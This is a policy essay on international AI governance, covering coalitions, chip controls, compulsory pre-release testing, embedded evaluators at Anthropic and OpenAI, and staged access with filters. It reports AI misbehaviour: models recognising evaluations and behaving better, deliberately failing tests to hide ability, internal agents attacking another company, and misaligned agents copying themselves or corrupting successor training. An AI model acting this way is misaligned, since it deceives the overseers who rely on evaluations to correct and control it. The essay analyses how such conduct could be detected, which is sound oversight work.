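Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint development project that excludes the United States and China. They compare four ways for a middle-sized country to get frontier AI. Buying access to closed models is cheap at first, but the seller can cut it off. Open-weight models are nearly free but lag behind, and building a national champion costs a lot and would probably lag behind too. They think only a joint project could reach the frontier affordably while leaving its members in control.

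Few countries could afford to train leading AI models alone. The cost of a leading training run is projected to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computers for it from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. Founding members would share the expense and the licences, and other countries could take part as research partners.

After the Anthropic shutdown, Carney warned about "over-reliance on certain models", compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis and called on countries to diversify, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

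The joint project would still run on American-designed chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so its members would exchange dependence on American models for dependence on American hardware. That is probably an improvement, because a chip already in a Dutch data centre keeps working after an export ban, while users can lose access to a model hosted in Texas the same day. But Belfield discusses an option that would remove this advantage by making chips slow down or stop unless they received regular electronic approval.

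### Forums that include rivals

The United Nations has the widest membership. All 193 member states could attend its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, along with companies and researchers (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A 40-member scientific panel presented evidence to the meeting but deliberately made no policy recommendations. The dialogue has no mandate beyond a second session in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion in which experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

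A much smaller group of rivals might act more decisively. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to advances in AI until someone can build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) takes wartime alliances as its model. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that the United States and China could likewise set aside their rivalry to face a common threat. The coalition would stop everyone from building superintelligence, including its own members, unlike a non-proliferation treaty, which keeps a weapon out of the wrong hands.

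MIRI concedes that people may object that the threat is not clear, external or even possible to defeat. This is a serious weakness in the analogy with wartime alliances. Nobody had to persuade Churchill in 1941 that Germany was dangerous, but in the scenario MIRI finds plausible, the US or Chinese government must first become fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Wartime alliances also tend to end with the war, as the one between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists did. However, rivals can cooperate on much less than a halt. The experts summarized by Tanner and colleagues suggest cooperating on responses to incidents involving open-weight models and on reporting AI risks to the financial system.

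Britain is trying to bring the same rivals together through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham began promoting the idea in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The plan has since become the Manchester Compact, which covers disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use and human oversight. The Prime Minister's Office defines oversight as people being able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

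The G20 also includes the European Union and the African Union, so Finland, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone are indirectly represented, although Norway and Bahrain are not. The drawback of this broad membership is that the G20 works by consensus, so a single large member can weaken the text of an agreement.

The compact could still be useful before anyone signs it. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A government without its own evaluators could take up that offer straight away.

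Britain's own position is a little weak, though, because it will be asking others for checks that it doesn't yet require at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The aim of being able to step in is also ambitious. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

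### When a country would join

Suppose a government cares only about its own country's interests. It will join a coalition if:

**value of access > cost of compliance + value of what it could get outside**

Access includes models, chips and help with testing. Compliance includes inspections, stricter rules and any trade with excluded countries that a member must give up. The last term is what the country could get without joining, such as free models or a deal with China. The table gives a hypothetical example, in billions of dollars a year.

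| What the country can get outside | Access | Compliance | Outside option | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only old open-weight models | 10 | 2 | 5 | Yes, because 10 is more than 7 |
| A very good open-weight model | 10 | 2 | 9 | No, because 10 is less than 11 |
| The same model, but too few chips to run it widely | 10 | 2 | 6 | Yes, because 10 is more than 8 |
| The same model, and chips from China | 10 | 2 | 8.5 | No, because 10 is less than 10.5 |

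The only change between the first two rows is that someone has released a better free model, which is enough to make the country lose interest in joining. With these numbers, it stays out whenever its outside option is worth more than 8. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that some open-weight models were only about three months behind closed ones in certain abilities, and the overall gap is similar today. A country that can get most of the benefit by waiting three months has little reason to let inspectors in.

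The third row shows why Amodei and Belfield rely on chips. Even if a model is free to download, a country needs a lot of hardware to run it for millions of people. In the second row, the coalition could also persuade the country to join by bringing the cost of compliance below 1, perhaps by accepting another member's test results instead of repeating the tests. Or members could stop companies from releasing their best models openly. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for such a ban as the models become more dangerous. But a ban would take useful tools away from researchers and small businesses, and Chinese developers could ignore it.

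The value of access depends on how long a country expects to keep it. Suppose a member that loses access without warning gets nothing from AI that year, because its hospitals and ministries have built their systems around the coalition's models. The country in the first row needs access to be worth more than 7 on average, so it will refuse to join if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30%. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June probably raised many governments' estimates of that chance. A guaranteed notice period might therefore attract more members than a better model would.

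The formula leaves out safety because safety gives most countries little reason to take on the burdens of membership. If a coalition prevents an engineered pandemic, people in Brazil are safer whether or not Brazil has joined. Safety is a stronger reason for the United States and China to join, because their own decisions change the size of the risk. This is the best reason to think that MIRI's alliance of rivals is possible.

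The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the same pattern. It offers members help with civilian nuclear power, and most countries accepted. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, because they valued the freedom to have nuclear weapons more than the help.

### Would exclusion make anyone safer?

Denying chips to a hostile government should limit how many dangerous models it can train and how many copies it can run. The benefit is larger if the government would otherwise use AI to attack its neighbours. Exclusion helps much less once something has gone wrong. An engineered virus would spread from a country outside the coalition to its members. An agent that had escaped its developer's control could run on computers in a country where members had no agreement and no contacts. Hospitals and power companies that cannot get good defensive tools are also easier to break into, and attackers often use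 one victim's computers to reach the next.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues against Amodei's plan that a closed group cannot verify what happens where it has no access, and that it lacks legitimacy because the countries expected to comply had no part in writing the rules. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were for rivals as well as friends, a lesson Amodei leaves out even though he often compares AI with nuclear weapons.

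Ryan's alternative would start with a UN General Assembly process on how to verify frontier AI. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting the standards, and arms control experts would help design checks that work between countries that distrust each other. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

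A small group can act sooner and grow later. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came 13 years after its founding, but by 2024 it had 178 member states, as Belfield notes. Negotiations that include everyone can also fail completely. Ryan mentions the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. Ryan concludes that governments should start early, but losing another decade would be very harmful if AI develops as fast as its developers expect.

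The reply is persuasive about much of what a coalition would do. Five governments could agree next month on how to test a model or report an accident, without excluding anyone. Other countries could copy the method without joining. But a small group cannot inspect a Chinese data centre, and it has no right to license models for the whole world.

It is less clear whether a coalition can win over countries after denying them chips. Belfield recognises that export controls encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that countries may resent being divided into those that can have a powerful technology and those that cannot. In 2024 Belfield thought that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. If so, a coalition has time to start offering chips to the countries it refused. If China builds that supply chain sooner, denying chips will have helped to create the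 outside option in the last row of the table.

Published conditions for entry would reduce this risk. China has a reason to consider inspections if any country that passes the same inspections can buy chips, but not if the members would exclude China whatever it did.

### China's offer and what poorer countries want

China is building its own institutions. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI rather than an exclusive club. The experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that few African countries and no Western ones had taken part, and one called the organisation "more of an optics exercise". They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models.

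Those models may matter more than the organisation, because they give every country a better alternative to joining an American-led coalition. China can therefore weaken that coalition without persuading anyone to join a Chinese one.

The United States' Pax Silica initiative aims to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Panama. The same experts wondered what the initiative had to offer, and many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Within a week of the Paris meeting in November, the United States and eight partners also agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The American government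 evidently doesn't object to coalitions as such, but it seems to prefer ones that deal with supply chains and China.

Poorer countries have different priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with things such as skills, computers and public institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

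Poorer governments may care just as much about safety and still stay out. Ryan points out that many of them are especially exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences. But access to a frontier model is worth little to a country without the staff or electricity to use it. Suppose access is worth $0.3 billion a year to such a country, compliance costs $0.1 billion and free models are worth $0.25 billion. The country stays out, because joining would bring it a net $0.2 billion, less than it gets from free models. If training offered only to members raised the value of access to $0.5 billion, it would join.

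Capacity-building would therefore make membership worthwhile for these countries, and it would cost little compared with frontier AI. It would be half the mandate of Belfield's agency. Amodei's coalition would share some benefits with developing countries, but Ryan objects that they appear in the essay only as recipients, with no say in what they receive.

### Which companies should belong

A coalition should include a company because it needs that company to keep a particular promise, not because the company is large or famous.

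| Type of company | What it could contribute | What might tempt it to weaken the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Early access for evaluators, incident reports, a working shutdown | Rules that suit its own methods and burden competitors |
| Open-weight developer | Tests before release, safeguards that are hard to remove | Each restriction on release threatens its business |
| Cloud provider | Reports of large data centres and very large computing jobs | It earns money from the customers it would report |
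| Chip maker | Records of who buys advanced chips and where they go | It loses a sale whenever the coalition refuses a buyer |

Belfield estimates that frontier AI governance could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Reports from six of them (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a registry of advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique ID, and the companies would log every transfer. Of these six, only Microsoft signed the declaration in Paris, so most of the companies that could tell a government where the chips are have not signed it.

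Cloud providers could warn governments about enormous undeclared training runs. Their customers might reasonably worry about surveillance, but Belfield describes checks that would help auditors find undeclared projects by showing whether chips were busy, without revealing what they were computing.

Open-weight developers are the hardest to include, because they cannot withdraw a dangerous model after release. If the coalition banned open release, developers such as Mistral would have a strong reason to leave. If it exempted open-weight models, anyone could get the same abilities as the models it covers without accepting any obligations. The most workable rule is probably to require testing before release, with stricter tests for more capable models and an exemption for weaker ones.

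Chinese open-weight developers would be especially valuable members, because their models are a large share of those a country can get without joining the coalition. They might also be easier to recruit than their government. A Chinese company joined the safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and a company can adopt a testing standard without waiting for its country to join. A coalition of governments and companies can therefore cover more developers than a treaty, at least where Beijing allows its companies to take part.

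Mensch's warning about standards applies to the smaller companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the tests, they might choose ones that cost millions of dollars to run, which a start-up could not afford. The Brookings proposal would include civil society in the process and have governments oversee it. Smaller developers and the businesses that deploy agents should also have a chance to object before a standard takes effect.

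Some forums already include a wider range of companies. In July 2026 the president of Rwanda, the head of Salesforce and the head of the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it would need a new mandate to work on the safety of agents. But its membership shows that chip makers and African presidents are willing to join the same body.

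The case against giving companies a vote is strongest for chip makers. Nvidia should supply its sales records but should not vote on which countries may buy chips, because it would profit from every approval.

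## Testing models before release

Governments in a coalition need to know how dangerous a new agent is before customers start using it. Pre-release testing measures a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour while the developer can still hold it back. In the United States this testing is voluntary, and the government's main evaluator cannot stop a release. Anthropic and Microsoft, which both signed the declaration in Paris, now want governments to make testing compulsory.

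### How an evaluator tests an agent

An evaluator testing whether a new agent could break into a hospital's network needs more access than an ordinary customer account provides. The customer version refuses many dangerous requests, so a test on it may measure the safeguards instead of the model's underlying ability. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards stripped back, according to Insurance Journal. An evaluator may also ask for the model's chain of thought (the notes it writes while working on a problem) and for checkpoints (copies saved at earlier stages of training). Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can refuse any of this or provide the model so late that there is little time to test it. METR raised this concern about OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

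The evaluator then chooses dangerous tasks. It cannot test the agent on a real hospital, so its engineers build an imitation on isolated computers, with staff accounts, invented patient records and a few security flaws. They divide the attack into stages, such as getting in, obtaining an administrator's password and copying the records, to see where the agent gets stuck. Other dangers need more indirect tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside teams assessed whether GPT-5 could help plan laboratory work. The company should explain which tools the agent will have after release, but it should not see the exact tasks, because it could train the model on them. The company can keep a subject out of the test by refusing to include it in the agreed scope.

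An agent may fail a test for reasons that would not stop a determined attacker, such as a badly worded instruction. Evaluators therefore try to draw out hidden ability, a process they call elicitation, by rewording the instructions, adding tools, giving the agent more time and sometimes training it further on similar tasks. The company needs to supply computing power, advice from its engineers and, for further training, some way to adjust the model's parameters. It has a good security reason to keep those parameters on its own computers. But if the evaluator tries less hard than an attacker would, the result shows only the minimum that the agent can do. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised o3's scores.

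Scoring also takes care. Suppose each attempt by the agent to break into the imitation hospital has a 5% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. An evaluator with time for ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator therefore needs many runs, and complete logs to distinguish near misses from hopeless failures. The company can limit both. Comparisons with older models help show what the new one adds. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made such comparisons when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

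Next, the evaluator writes a report. Companies usually want to see it before publication and remove confidential material. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the report comes out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use right away, but much less so for a finding that is only embarrassing.

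Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. It helps to agree beforehand what result would prevent release, since a company that has already scheduled the launch will be tempted to accept a failing score. In a voluntary arrangement, the company makes the final decision and can release a model even if it did badly on every test.

### What the United States asks of developers

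On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department. The agreements cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, so CAISI can now test models from five developers. Meta was not among them. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic submits its models to both bodies.

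By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But it had fewer than 200 staff and no legal power to demand a model or block one, and companies could withdraw from the agreements at any time, as The Next Web reported. It was also exposed to politics. The White House pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. Good evaluators often come from the companies they evaluate, so a government that rejects anyone with such ties will have few good candidates.

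President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June, in the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models.

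Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this as a month of testing before public release, but 30 days is the maximum, and a company that gave the government two days would still be taking part. The public may also get the model later than the trusted partners do, which could leave more time for testing.

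The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Secrecy makes it hard for developers to train for the test, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Because the test covers only cyber abilities, the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus. CAISI's evaluations also cover biological weapons and autonomous behaviour.

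The order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence. The White House also said that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Voluntary testing could begin without waiting for Congress, and CAISI's staff have learned a good deal from it, but a developer with an alarming model can decline to take part.

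Two weeks later, at Évian, the G7 leaders agreed unanimously to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models, as Bitter reports. This could let a country such as Canada use British or American results instead of repeating every test. The sentence they agreed to includes no named evaluator, no deadline and no guidance on what a country should do when a model fails.

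### Evaluators inside the companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, so that it could study the risks from agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

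In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

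METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Both estimates are very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. No test of a finished model could have produced these estimates, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

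A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White argues that the missing information could help other developers speed up, but accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

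Anthropic's worry that publication would speed up its competitors is reasonable, and is even a safety argument for not publishing. It is a much weaker reason not to show the report to a few officials in confidence. A coalition could settle this in advance by requiring companies to send the unredacted version of every report to a government evaluator, whose staff already handle secrets. Legislators could then at least ask that evaluator whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

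In September Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements for four organisations, each with its own subject.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with limits on what employees say |
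| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks | Its findings, subject to redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

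Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition, that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's warning that was never recorded could therefore stay secret if OpenAI declined to confirm it. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

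Transluce begins a six-week assessment in early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish anything about it. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than giving them only to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the terms do not provide for sending a copy to any government.

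Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

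Critics also doubt the evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR does seem willing to displease Anthropic, since it told readers how much of the best evidence was missing, and it took no payment for the work. But even with goodwill on both sides, METR lacks independent authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a report it disliked.

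### Who would run compulsory tests

A law could require companies to take part. In September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger oversight, and bills in the US Congress would require evaluations. But the companies' own proposals are more detailed than one might expect from firms asking for regulation.

Amodei models his plan for mandatory tests on aviation regulation. In the United States, a new airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and the agency can ground it later if it proves dangerous. Amodei would likewise let the government reverse the release of an AI model. He thinks more aggressive rules may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

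The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial condition exempts universities and start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with an extremely dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense.

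Covered developers would test for the four risks that Amodei names, which range from biological weapons to automated AI research. They would publish a summary when they release a more capable model and a broader risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would examine the models, see the unredacted risk report, ask questions and publish its own view. A government agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

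The framework is less strict than aviation rules. It does not clearly require an outside evaluator to finish testing before each release, so a dangerous model could reach customers before it is restricted. That might be tolerable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight model.

The framework also offers governments several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, with temporary measures in an emergency. Another option would let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding that a model was too dangerous, and not on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would then have no grounds to act if intelligence officers knew of a danger that a competent evaluator had missed. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want such limits. The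 Next Web reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A government with an unrestricted power to block models could use that power to punish a company in a similar dispute.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory government tests before release for the models that define the frontier. Companies would still test their own models, and qualified third parties would assess them too. Governments would build on existing industry practice and involve company experts from the start, but would keep authority over the requirements and important decisions. However, companies would have considerable influence over the government tests if these were mostly copied from their own.

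| | Who tests? | Who decides about release? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arrangements today | CAISI and security agencies, if the company agrees | The company | Nobody needs to, because the evaluators cannot block a model |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator, later perhaps a government agency | The company at first, but an agency or a court can intervene | The developer, through fast judicial review |
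| Microsoft's proposal | The developer, third parties and, at the frontier, the government | The government, for the most serious decisions | Its executive summary does not specify, but the tests would be "under the rule of law" |

Anthropic's framework lets a developer challenge a penalty but gives a hospital no way to challenge an agency's decision to do nothing. A legislature could fix this by letting people at risk ask a court to make the agency explain its decision.

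Anthropic's framework covers who pays the evaluator more carefully. Private security companies choose and pay their own auditors, which helps explain why some got certificates they did not deserve. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common fund could pay them. With both measures, an evaluator would not lose business by being strict. Government testing avoids the problem, but it needs technical staff whom governments struggle to recruit.

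The most workable law would probably combine the two proposals by having the government test the most capable models before release and giving developers a quick appeal. The developer should have to hold the model back while a court hears the appeal, since otherwise the model could already be out by the time the government won.

### What two evaluators can catch

Countries in a coalition will want to share test results, because testing is expensive and developers do not want to repeat the same tests for each country. Microsoft proposes that governments recognise each other's assessments where their requirements and methods are equivalent. But making the methods too similar has a drawback.

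Suppose that 100 models are dangerous and that a British and a Canadian evaluator each miss 20% of them. If their errors are independent, the Canadians will catch 80% of the 20 models that the British miss, so only four get past both. If the two evaluators run the same tests, the Canadians miss the same 20 models, and the second evaluation adds expense without catching any more dangerous models.

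Independent tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose each evaluator wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and a warning from either one delays a release. The table includes a case where the evaluators run the same tests on half the models and independent tests on the rest.

| How the evaluators test | Dangerous models that both miss | Safe models that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 4% | 19% |
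| Same tests for half the models | 12% | 14.5% |
| Same tests for every model | 20% | 10% |

A government could reduce the false alarms by blocking a model only when both evaluators flag it. But if the tests are independent, 36% of dangerous models would then pass, which is worse than relying on one evaluator. It would be better to test a model a third time when only one evaluator flags it. A false alarm would then delay a safe model by a few weeks, which is usually much less harmful than releasing a dangerous one.

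The shared standard should therefore cover the risks, the minimum access, the number of attempts and the form of the report, so that results are comparable. Each evaluator should write some of its own tasks and keep them secret. A few common tasks are still useful for checking whether two evaluators score the same behaviour in the same way. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A test can be repeatable without every country using it, if its designers let another evaluator check it in confidence.

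In practice, two evaluators will rarely be fully independent. If a company gives both a weaker version of the model than the one it releases, both will underestimate the danger. They will also both underestimate it if the model can recognise tests in general and behaves better during them.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model might behave more carefully when it detects that it is being tested. This is the main technical objection to relying on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

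Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in a task it classifies as a likely test. If it classifies 96% of an evaluator's tasks that way, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of them. The true rate is 25 times higher, yet the evaluator might honestly report that the model is very safe.

The 96% figure does not prove that this happens, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act exactly as it would otherwise. But good behaviour and successful concealment can look the same. When the institute replayed a cyber test that had gone wrong, newer Claude models attacked less than older ones, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

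Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, for instance by copying tasks, files and messages from real work at the company. They can also compare checkpoints to see whether misbehaviour falls only as suspicion rises. Interpretability researchers, such as those at Goodfire, examine the calculations inside a model, which may reveal something that its written reasoning leaves out. Evaluators with access to the raw chain of thought can also exclude the runs in which the model mentions a test. In the example above, they would then see the true rate of 5%, but only 4% of the runs would remain, so they would need to do a great many. Excluding runs works only if the model writes its suspicion down, and one of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

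A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in tests of ability. If an agent breaks into the imitation hospital, it can do so whether or not it suspected a test. A model could fail on purpose to hide what it can do, but further training often helps to recover the ability. Evaluators should therefore be more confident in a finding that a model can do something dangerous than in a finding that it would never choose to.

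Governments can also keep checking agents after release. CAISI's agreements already allow this, and a developer's records of real use can show behaviour that no test produced. Some customers would bear the risk in the meantime, so a cautious developer would start with few users and limit the agent's tools.

### Agents at work before release

Even a perfect test just before release would come too late for some dangers. Developers use their best models internally before release, often for months, to write code and run experiments. These agents may have access to the company's research computers and to the next model in training, access that few customers' agents will have.

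Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor. Its success would depend partly on the company's monitoring and how quickly staff responded to a warning, neither of which an evaluator can measure by testing the model alone.

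The compulsory proposals cover part of this. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would include internal models substantially riskier than the ones it sells, and the outside evaluator would review them. But six months is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. Microsoft wants limits on autonomous AI research, with stricter safeguards as systems become more capable and need less human direction.

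Developers save new checkpoints constantly, and waiting 30 days for approval of each one would halt research. A law could instead require a test when a company first gives a new model wide access to its internal systems, and again when the model gains a significant new power, such as permission to start training runs without human approval. Evaluators who already work on site could do much of this testing in days.

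A government would still need to know when a company had reached one of these points. Outsiders can see a product launch but not an engineer giving an agent a new password. Embedded evaluators could report such changes directly to the government, if their agreements allowed it. Protected channels for whistleblowers, which the governments in Paris promised to provide, would help at companies that had not let evaluators in.

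## Sharing access to powerful models while limiting misuse

Even after tests show that a new model is very good at finding software flaws, someone has to decide who may use it. If a hospital and a thief get the model on the same day, the thief has the advantage, because one unfixed flaw may be enough to break in, while the hospital has to fix nearly all of them. The usual compromise is to give defenders access first. Anthropic tried this with its Mythos models in 2026, until the US government intervened for 18 days in June.

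### How developers limit misuse

Staged access means releasing a powerful model to vetted users first and more widely later. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it was worried about disinformation.

Customer checks establish who a user is and what they are allowed to do. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Such checks matter because the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is criminal. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks, steal passwords and write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), and a criminal hacker would give a model much the same instructions. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and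 under what authorization".

Filters are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and has strict filters, while Mythos 5 was for selected defenders and has fewer. Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to stop people from using it to write malware or exploits, while still allowing ordinary debugging. The filters also block many requests that fall between these two categories and are probably harmless, because stricter filters miss fewer attacks.

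Cautious filters also block honest users. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests about security come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks 99 requests from attackers and 4,995 from honest users, so 98% of the blocked requests are honest. Verifying customers can spare a hospital engineer, for example, most of these blocks.

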